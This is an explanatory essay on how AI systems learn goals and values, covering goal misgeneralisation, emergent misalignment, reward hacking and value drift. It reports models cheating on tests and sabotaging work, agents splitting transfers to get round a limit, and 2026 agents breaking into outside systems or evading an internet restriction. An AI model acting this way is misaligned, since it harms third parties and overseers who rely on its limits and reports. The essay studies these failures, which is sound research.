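If two goals earn the same reward in training, which one a learner adopts depends partly on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to favour goals that rely on simpler features or that give it something to aim for more often. They trained an agent to reach yellow diagonal lines in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Although nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

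In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

More varied training data can separate such goals, but only if the situations where they lead to different behaviour carry enough weight. If one CoinRun level in 50 has the coin elsewhere, a policy that ignores coins loses at most 0.2 of the 10 available points on average. At one level in 10,000 it loses at most 0.001, so training does almost nothing to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward is vulnerable in this way when such situations are rare enough. It proposes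 minimising the largest expected regret over the possible mixes of levels instead. A policy that ignores the coin then loses up to 10 points, however rare such levels were originally. The paper proves that this method withstands the shift. However, the method can only give extra weight to situations that the training environment can produce, so it can't account for fish disease if the dam's simulator doesn't include it.

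Designers may also fail to notice which kind of variety is missing from training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave protection but no points. In 25-step episodes, monsters were nearly always present, and an agent trained on these kept picking up shields in longer episodes even after it had destroyed every monster. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not do this. The first agent had been rewarded for collecting apples and not for collecting shields, but preferring shields had worked well enough during training.

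The goal a large language model learns also depends on the concepts it learned from text before it received any human feedback. A network trained from scratch on CoinRun starts with no concept of a coin, but a language model already has some representation of honesty, sarcasm and villainy. A small amount of training can strengthen one of these representations instead of building a new rule.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

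In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the effect differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

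As in goal misgeneralisation, the training examples fit more than one goal. They fit "write insecure code", but also "act like someone who would give a user insecure code". This isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralisation, though, because the examples were themselves bad.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model that had learned to give wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suspect that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps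 because the model already represents it.

Later studies found the effect less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code, only two showed it in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in only one run, so the effect also depends on chance in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill at writing insecure code. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice made all 12 models score worse on the alignment test, and early stopping couldn't prevent this without giving up more of the performance on the trained task. Some of that decline may not be emergent, because the test includes questions about harm and safety that are close to the training material.

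Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on questions outside the training subject, and expressed each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The averages ranged from 0.001 for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion, and they had no clear relation to size. Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible, but their correlation depends on models above 200 billion parameters and the largest model here had 70 billion, so both results could be right. Insecure code also gave an average rate of zero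 on the original eight questions, which fits with Schreiber and Goldstein having found no reliable effect in smaller models.

Both extreme results are hard to interpret. The Ministral model also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect damage to its skills. The fine-tuning method adjusted only part of the Qwen model's network, which may be why so little changed. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

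### Whether values are stored together

Training on bad code also changed models' answers about violence, which suggests that models do not keep each value separately. Wang and colleagues looked for the connection in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable kinds of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found that the one that most strongly controlled misalignment is active on speech by morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

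Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it reads before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because that makes such code more likely, and the model takes on the character's other behavior too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

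The broad change may also be easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who reached this conclusion by comparing how efficient and stable the two solutions are. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, and no run learned the advice equally well while staying much better aligned. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful its answers became. This is further evidence that the outcome depends on what the model had already learned.

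Models seem to store values in several overlapping groups rather than on a single scale from good to evil. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature related to sarcasm did produce errors. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. Personas are only one explanation. Others involve the intent that the training examples imply or properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues observe that nobody has been able to test these explanations against each other, because each is based on different models and data.

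Bundling can also help developers. Wang and colleagues cut a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 0.1% by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code, and good health advice worked nearly as well. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated data may have suppressed the misalignment without undoing it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that rapid recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it reappeared in response to particular prompts, a few of them harmless.

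This means that when values are learned from feedback, testing only the trained behaviour can miss changes elsewhere. It also means that a value that can be stated briefly in English may not be stored separately in the network, so later training could alter it.

### What it takes to call a tendency a goal

The CoinRun agent is a network that turns pixels into button presses. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, its habit of running right can count as a goal even if the agent doesn't want anything or plan. The behaviour only has to accomplish some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible. The task must be non-trivial because any behaviour maximises some invented reward, such as one point for doing exactly that.

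Langosco and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing two explanations of a course of behaviour $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of seeing the trajectory $\tau$ from a system that pursues some reward function $R$, averaged over the candidates with weights $\eta(R)$ for how plausible each one is beforehand. $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the probability of seeing it from a "device", a fixed rule $d$ for reacting to what is in front of it. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$. A test of this definition used constructed paths through a grid, with one candidate goal for each square. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9% of coming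 from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 7%.

Experiments can test claims about which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" describe the agent equally well as long as the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "go right" was the better description. The critic, a second part of the system that had learned during training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. A single training run had therefore produced two different substitutes for the coin, one in the agent's behavior and one in the critic's estimates.

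The definition still leaves much to judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never specify how low a reward has to be. Their calculation also needs a list of candidate goals with prior weights, and quickly becomes impractical outside small environments. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. The term "goal" suits emergent misalignment less well than it suits CoinRun. The weaker term "tendency" fits the emergent misalignment data better, because a model that gives malicious answers to a fifth of a set of questions isn't carrying out any harmful task nearly as well as possible.

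The definition also leaves open whether the agent is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. An optimiser and a non-optimiser could play CoinRun the same way, but if the game gained a level editor, only an optimiser would have a reason to use it.

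## Gaining power as a change of distribution

A level editor would give the CoinRun agent options that it never had in training. Developers make a similar change when they connect a language model, trained on ratings of its written answers, to tools, bank accounts or machinery. The argument that such power shifts are especially dangerous for learned values has four premises:

1. People give their feedback while the system is weak.
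2. Some options exist only for a strong system.
3. Nobody has rated what the system does with those options.
4. Mistakes with them may be irreversible.

If all four are true, developers can't use feedback to find out in advance how the system will use its new power, and they may have no chance to correct it afterwards. This doesn't mean the system will use the power badly.

### What can be said against each premise

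Developers can keep collecting feedback after a system leaves the laboratory, extending its powers in small steps and gathering new ratings after each one. In an essay written after the one on dangerous inputs, Carlsmith suggests raising a system's intelligence only while it has no options for going rogue, then training and testing it at the new level. He accepts that a system must still move from safe inputs to dangerous ones if it is ever to hold real power. Small steps also help only if raters can judge each new situation. In the experiment with corrupted images, supervisors facing images they couldn't judge reliably made a stronger model less accurate than themselves.

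One reason to doubt that strong systems have new options is that most large actions consist of small ones. Raters' judgments about the purchase of one field are relevant to the purchase of a thousand. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that agents build complex sequences from basic actions that can each look harmless. If a system buys every field around a village, the village may lose its school and its shop, even though no single sale looked objectionable.

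Zhao's proof shows that feedback doesn't determine behaviour in unseen situations, but what a model learned from other data still can. This makes the lack of ratings a weaker reason to expect failure. For example, a language model's training text includes accounts of villages flooded by reservoirs, so the model can predict that people would object without needing a rating. Carlsmith thinks that identifying actions that comply with instructions may be similar to image classification, provided the system isn't deceiving its developers. Image classifiers often label unfamiliar photographs correctly, even though they seem to do it in unhuman ways and make some mistakes that no person would make.

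Raters can also judge options that exist only in a description or simulation. This helps, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that written scenarios usually point out the morally relevant facts and offer a short list of actions. A working agent might have to piece together the same facts from emails, files and chat messages, and nobody tells it it is facing a moral choice.

Whether a mistake is irreversible depends partly on the people who grant the authority. If they can stop the system, reverse its payments and restore its files, they can learn from the mistake. Some losses are permanent whatever they do, and these require a very low failure rate. If each use of a dangerous option carries an independent probability $p$ of an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one in $n$ uses is

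$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 uses is 63%. Keeping it below 1% requires a $p$ of about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low from testing alone, developers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange safely when the option is dangerous.

### The valley system takes over the basin

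When the valley system controlled one dam, with a limit of 5% a day, the valley lost some pasture or some fish eggs in the worst months. Once the conservation version runs the whole basin, it could dry out a whole district to keep the fish alive elsewhere. Its ecologists judged forecasts by species numbers, so the learned reward may give the district's farms no weight.

The reflective version might avoid this, because residents did object to flooded pasture. But with its new budget, it could buy out the households that complain, and the residents who remained would approve of how it managed the river. When the system controlled only one dam, it could not choose whose wishes counted, so it never received a low rating for doing so. Both versions also select from far more options than before, which makes them more likely to choose one that the learned reward mistakenly rates highly.

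The government could give the system control of one more dam each season and collect new ratings each time. The raters would notice dry fields within weeks. They would probably not notice that the system was pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it if the wells took ten years to fail. And if the only tributary where some fish lived ran dry for a week in August, ratings collected in September would come too late to save the fish.

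The system doesn't have to become more intelligent for this to happen. The same policy that ran the dam now has more options, and its engineers might see nothing unusual in its behaviour until it used one of the new ones.

### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a more dramatic gain in power. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will begin to work well across many new domains but its alignment will fail to keep up, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. His reason is that acting on a mistaken belief produces results that reveal the mistake, as when an engineer miscalculates the pressure on a dam and it leaks. But a system that competently pursues the wrong goal gets the results it was aiming for, and nothing in those results pushes it back towards the goal its designers intended.

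Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the intelligence it produced also proved useful for building rockets, which no ancestor needed. People's concern for leaving descendants did not extend to new circumstances in the same way. They invented contraception, and many use it to have fewer children than they could.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that this history has a cause that AI training lacks. Evolution shaped people's genes, and through them the brain's learning rules and innate rewards. Each person then learned far more in a lifetime, but most of that knowledge died with them. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, human abilities grew enormously with hardly any genetic change. AI training loses no comparable amount of learning, because it directly adjusts the network that will act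 and keeps the result. Pope also denies that modern tastes show values failing to generalise. People who love ice cream learned to love it by eating it, so they formed that taste in the modern environment rather than in the Stone Age.

Pope's reply removes much of the evidence for a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't show that values generalise as far as skills do. The basin example doesn't depend on such a jump, since a government decree is enough. The evolutionary comparison also includes values that have lasted. People try to avoid being hit by cars, for instance, although no early human saw one.

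Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. People often write about their values, so language models learn a great deal about them early in training. Developers can often get a working reward model by adding a small component to a language model. And a system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it's bad, usually with little loss.

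Soares could accept most of this, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Reward models also generalise less well than Millidge's argument suggests. The student model trained on HelpSteer3 labels did only slightly better than chance on another dataset about helpfulness. Caution cannot always prevent harm either, because the basin system has to release some water every day, and in a drought every schedule harms someone. Millidge's argument is most useful if developers can make a system's judgement control its actions, at least enough that it refuses whatever it recognises as unacceptable.

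### Rejecting dangerous options

Carlsmith wants safety to depend on refusals of this kind. He is responding to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machine learning will produce systems with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would destroy what people value. Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong long-term goal could be disastrous if a very powerful system pursued it without limit. But he thinks developers only need a system that follows instructions and rejects options for *rogue behaviour*, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than one they could trust to steer the long-term future.

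The motivation he has in mind applies to actions, not outcomes. A system that refuses to lie rules out an action if it is a lie. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number it will tell in its lifetime, so it would refuse to lie now even if it could foresee that this would lead it to tell five lies later. Refusing to lie gives it no reason to acquire power, whereas an aim such as minimising lies everywhere would.

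Carlsmith thinks such refusals tolerate more error than long-term goals. He imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. The second system may still refuse the lies that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about odd cases but agree about all the ordinary ones. Similarly, a system needs a less exact concept of a cat to recognise one in a photograph than to create the most catlike image possible.

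A system that searches harder for ways around a refusal needs a more accurate concept of what to refuse. Suppose a system's flawed concept leads it to misclassify one in 1,000 unacceptable plans as acceptable, and that these errors are independent. It has about a 1% chance of misclassifying at least one plan if it considers 10 unacceptable ones, and is almost certain to if it considers 10,000. It doesn't have to carry out a misclassified plan, but it has a reason to if the plan would serve an ambitious goal it is pursuing.

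Carlsmith treats this problem, known as the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, as one of the main difficulties. If the basin system is forbidden to evict anyone, it might cut a village's water allocation until the inhabitants leave. He expects the problem to be worst when a system has many routes to power, so he wants developers to restrict its options as well as train its motives. Customers make this harder, because they will want systems that pursue results over years, and power is useful for almost any such task.

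The refusal also needs the right weight. A large enough prize will outweigh a refusal that is too weak, while one that is too strong may make the system so cautious about breaking the rule that it is useless. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea. If a system comes to understand the world in new terms, its old concept of lying might also no longer apply in the same way. And a system may be *scheming*, which means that it behaves well under observation in order to gain power later, and this would make tests on safe inputs misleading.

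Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, concludes that relying on strange motives in systems more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous, though it might work. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work they can still check. He says Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows that generalisation will be imperfect, but not that the errors will include a catastrophic bid for power in the situations developers actually face.

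### From chat to agentic tasks

Carlsmith is hopeful partly because he thinks current chatbots behave fairly well in situations outside their training. He thinks more advanced systems could do a great deal of useful and safe work if they followed instructions about as reliably. But good conduct in chat may not carry over to *agentic tasks*, in which a model takes actions through tools.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that developers have mostly assumed this transfer. Standard feedback training covers only written answers, and training with tools has usually aimed at competence. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) similarly points out that ratings of isolated outputs ignore the cumulative consequences of a series of tool calls. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried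 them out as agents, without any trick to get past their training. They call the evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the gap generally is.

The most direct evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025). The researchers trained models on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, in which a model could earn the reward by cheating on the tests. Models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. The researchers then gave these models ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but on some agentic ones it remained at up to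 70% of its original rate.

This supports the premise about missing ratings, because safety training corrected the behaviour it covered and left much of the rest unchanged. It is less clear that power played a role, because the models had already learned to misbehave while working on programming tasks, and an agentic test may have resembled those tasks more closely than a chat does.

Dubiński and colleagues' experiments show that resemblance alone can have this effect. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4%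 of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a prompt asked it to format its answers like code. The model could only write text with or without these cues, so they gave it no new options.

They also imitated the order of events at Anthropic by training GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test and fell to 0.41% with the coding prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern, but their effect was far larger. The GPT-4o experiment trained on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and it didn't include agentic tasks.

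Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of Anthropic's experiment with four open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the models often learned to cheat but became misaligned only inconsistently. When they told the models about the possible cheats and asked them not to cheat, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When they put the information into about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

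The misalignment that Golechha and colleagues found was very uneven. One Olmo model with 7 billion parameters failed 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Testing with those questions alone would have missed most of the problem. They don't report any later safety training on chat prompts, so their study doesn't test whether agentic misbehaviour would persist after such training.

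Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misalignment. They trained two open models on varied programming tasks and let them discover the cheats themselves. Both models learned to cheat often, and the cheating partly carried over to new tasks. But they scored about zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests, including the agentic ones, except for one kind of failure that one model already showed before this training. Both models did become misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that giving models documents about cheating may lead them to associate it with a malicious character. They also say that their own training may have been too weak.

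The gap between chat and agentic tasks may therefore depend on how the misbehaviour arose. It also depends on the remedy, since Yudelson and Ivanov list more diverse safety training among the measures that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues.

### What happened when two models could transfer money

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of new options more directly. They asked two open models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. The models received the same prompts and rules with and without a tool for making transfers. Each model was tested on about 250 prompts in three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 runs.

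| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The figures are rates of rule violations. Llama had none in text-only runs. In one example, a model that the paper doesn't name was asked to transfer $2,000. It refused when it could only write, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. Mistral's violation rate in emergencies was 18% both with and without the tool, although the abstract says that both models complied perfectly in text.

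A model without the tool can break the rules only by giving prohibited advice, while a model with the tool can also attempt a prohibited transfer, so the design itself could produce some increase in violations. The "up to 85%" figure is for one model and one kind of prompt. Both models were old by 2026, and the study covers only one task.

It's also unclear why the models broke the rules. If they had knowingly exceeded the limit for the sake of something more important, we would expect emergencies to produce the most violations, but for Llama they produced the fewest. Violations were most common when the prompt called the payment an internal adjustment or required a calculation, which suggests that confusion played a part. But the limit was in the prompt, and Llama could apply it correctly when it only had to write an answer. At the least, this shows that what a model says about a rule is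 poor evidence of whether it will follow the rule when it acts.

A system that blocks prohibited transfers can hide a model's tendency to attempt them. In the runs that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation 82% of the time when the simulated bank blocked such transfers, but completed one only 41% of the time when the bank allowed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk.

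### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved much more capable systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in July. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

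An agent can exceed its authority because its values have changed, because it never learned the relevant value, or because it doesn't understand how far its authority extends. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, emphasise the last of these. They call an action over-privileged if the authority it uses, $\mathrm{auth}(a)$, goes beyond the authority the user granted, $A$:

$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A$$

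The text a model reads often doesn't specify $A$. A user who asks an agent to tidy a folder rarely adds that the agent may not touch the rest of the account. Li and Zhao cite a study in which leading models used no more authority than the task needed in fewer than 15% of requests, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. One reason was that the broader tools required fewer details, such as a folder name, which made them easier to use.

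Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, and that a separate mechanism should check every action against the authority granted. The case for an outside check is strong, but the claim about training goes too far, because developers can write the limits into the prompt and train a model to respect them. Yu and colleagues' models still broke a written limit, so missing information can't explain every failure.

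Anthropic's incident best fits a poor understanding of scope, because the test was misconfigured and the model may have had good reason to think that a real system was part of the exercise. The Hugging Face attack looks more like a value that the agents never learned. If they were mainly trying to discover how the scoring worked, they acted as if doing well on the test mattered more than leaving other people's systems alone. But the test asked them to break into computers, which made the boundary easy to misread. The agent in September had a clearer signal, because it got past a restriction meant to stop it, but it may have treated the restriction as a technical fault.

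None of these reports establishes that an agent's values had changed. That would take evidence that the same system had earlier respected such limits in similar situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues had this kind of evidence because they tested their models before and after the training that taught the models to cheat. Developers could rerun the tasks from the incidents with the limits stated explicitly. If the agents then stayed within the limits, the problem was probably scope. If they showed that they understood the limits and crossed them anyway, a clearer prompt would not be enough.

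## Drift under further training and over long tasks

Comparing a system's conduct before and after an event can show that it changed, but not why. Suppose the valley system begins to neglect a rare mussel that it used to protect. The engineers may have retrained it on last season's ratings, which changed its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Or the weights may be the same, and the change may come from its *context*, the text it reads before each decision, which now includes a year of complaints from farmers. The system may also have reasoned its way to a new interpretation of its target, for example by concluding that the mussel isn't a native species because it came up the river on barges in 1850.

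The remedy for drift depends on its cause. Engineers can clear a context in seconds, but they have to retrain the network or restore an earlier version to undo a change in its weights. If an argument caused the drift, the system may think of it again after either fix.

### Telling the causes apart

To find the cause, the engineers could test the old and the new network on the same decisions, each with last year's context and with this year's. If the new network neglects the mussel even with last year's context, training changed the network. If the old network neglects it with this year's context, the context is enough to cause the neglect. Reasoning is harder to isolate because what a language model writes while reasoning becomes part of its context. The engineers could delete the reasoning and keep the complaints, or give a fresh copy of the model only the argument about barges. Even then,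 the reasons that a model writes down may not be what determined its choice.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, isolated the effect of context. They took long programming sessions, copied the context at several points, and asked a model with that context an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. Their drift gap at point $t$, averaged over a set of questions $P$, is

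$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big(J^{\text{filler}}_{t,p} - J^{\text{session}}_{t,p}\Big)$$

where $J$ is a rating from 0 to 3 of how closely the answer keeps to the model's usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models the gap was at least 0.30. It was often there at the earliest measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Unrelated sessions had about as much effect as the real one, so the particular history mattered little. Inserting one short reminder of the model's role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested.

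These results are more about how a model talks than what it values. A model that answers "Python" when it would normally say it has no preferences may still refuse and allow all the same things.

### Which stage of training sets a model's stances

For changes in the weights, the most detailed evidence comes from Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, who tested models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. They asked 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at point $t$ in training. The *drift magnitude* between two points is

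$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

They also measured *drift time*, the share of the training steps that pass before a stance comes close to its highest or lowest level.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, had most of its effect on models' values early in training. Within the first 9% of training steps on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, one Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration. The same model trained on Alpaca, whose examples came from a language model, became 15 points more likely to answer supportively and hardly more likely to answer neutrally. The datasets explain the difference. Among the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive, although both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

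Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on comparisons, which generally changed the stances less. They compared three methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method with a separate reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
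|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That description fits the change on abortion, but the 27-point rise on climate change is larger than some of the effects they attribute to fine-tuning.

They attribute this to the small *value gap* in ordinary comparison datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the exact solution for the policy given earlier, in which training does not change the odds between a supportive and an opposing answer if both earn the same score.

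To test the explanation, the researchers had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labelled the same side as preferred. When they labelled the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because its KL penalty kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model, and PPO changed the stances more when the penalty was weaker. Comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but only if the two answers express different values and the training method allows the policy to move away from the fine-tuned model.

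These models' stances came mostly from example answers, many of which a language model had written, and training on comparisons largely left them unchanged, so calling them "learned from human feedback" is misleading. If such a stance later survives a distribution shift, that is weak evidence that values people taught through ratings would survive it too.

The experiments leave many questions open. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, and the comparisons a developer collects about dangerous requests will have a much larger value gap than those in UltraFeedback. A stance on immigration is an opinion expressed in text, and it may behave differently from a commitment that guides action.

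Some evidence from larger models is consistent with this. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two behaved similarly on moral dilemmas, on harmful requests and in a programming environment where they could cheat. The team warns that this may not hold for other developers' models. The comparison also doesn't show where the values in the fine-tuning examples came from, since developers can use earlier models' answers as examples. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait.

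### Reversion under further tuning

Values that fine-tuning sets quickly may also be quick to go. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they had after pretraining, a property they call *elasticity*. They treat training as data compression. A network with limited capacity has to divide it among the datasets it learns from, and the largest dataset gets the most. When a little new data arrives, the smaller datasets lose out first. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further:

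$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \;\approx\; |D_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the pretraining or alignment dataset, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the model fits that dataset after the disturbance. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The theorem behind this assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, so for real systems the formula is closer to an analogy than a prediction.

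To test whether a model returns to an earlier state of fine-tuning more easily than it moves to a later one, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of each model during fine-tuning and trained the snapshots on one another's answers. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest difference was 0.0002.

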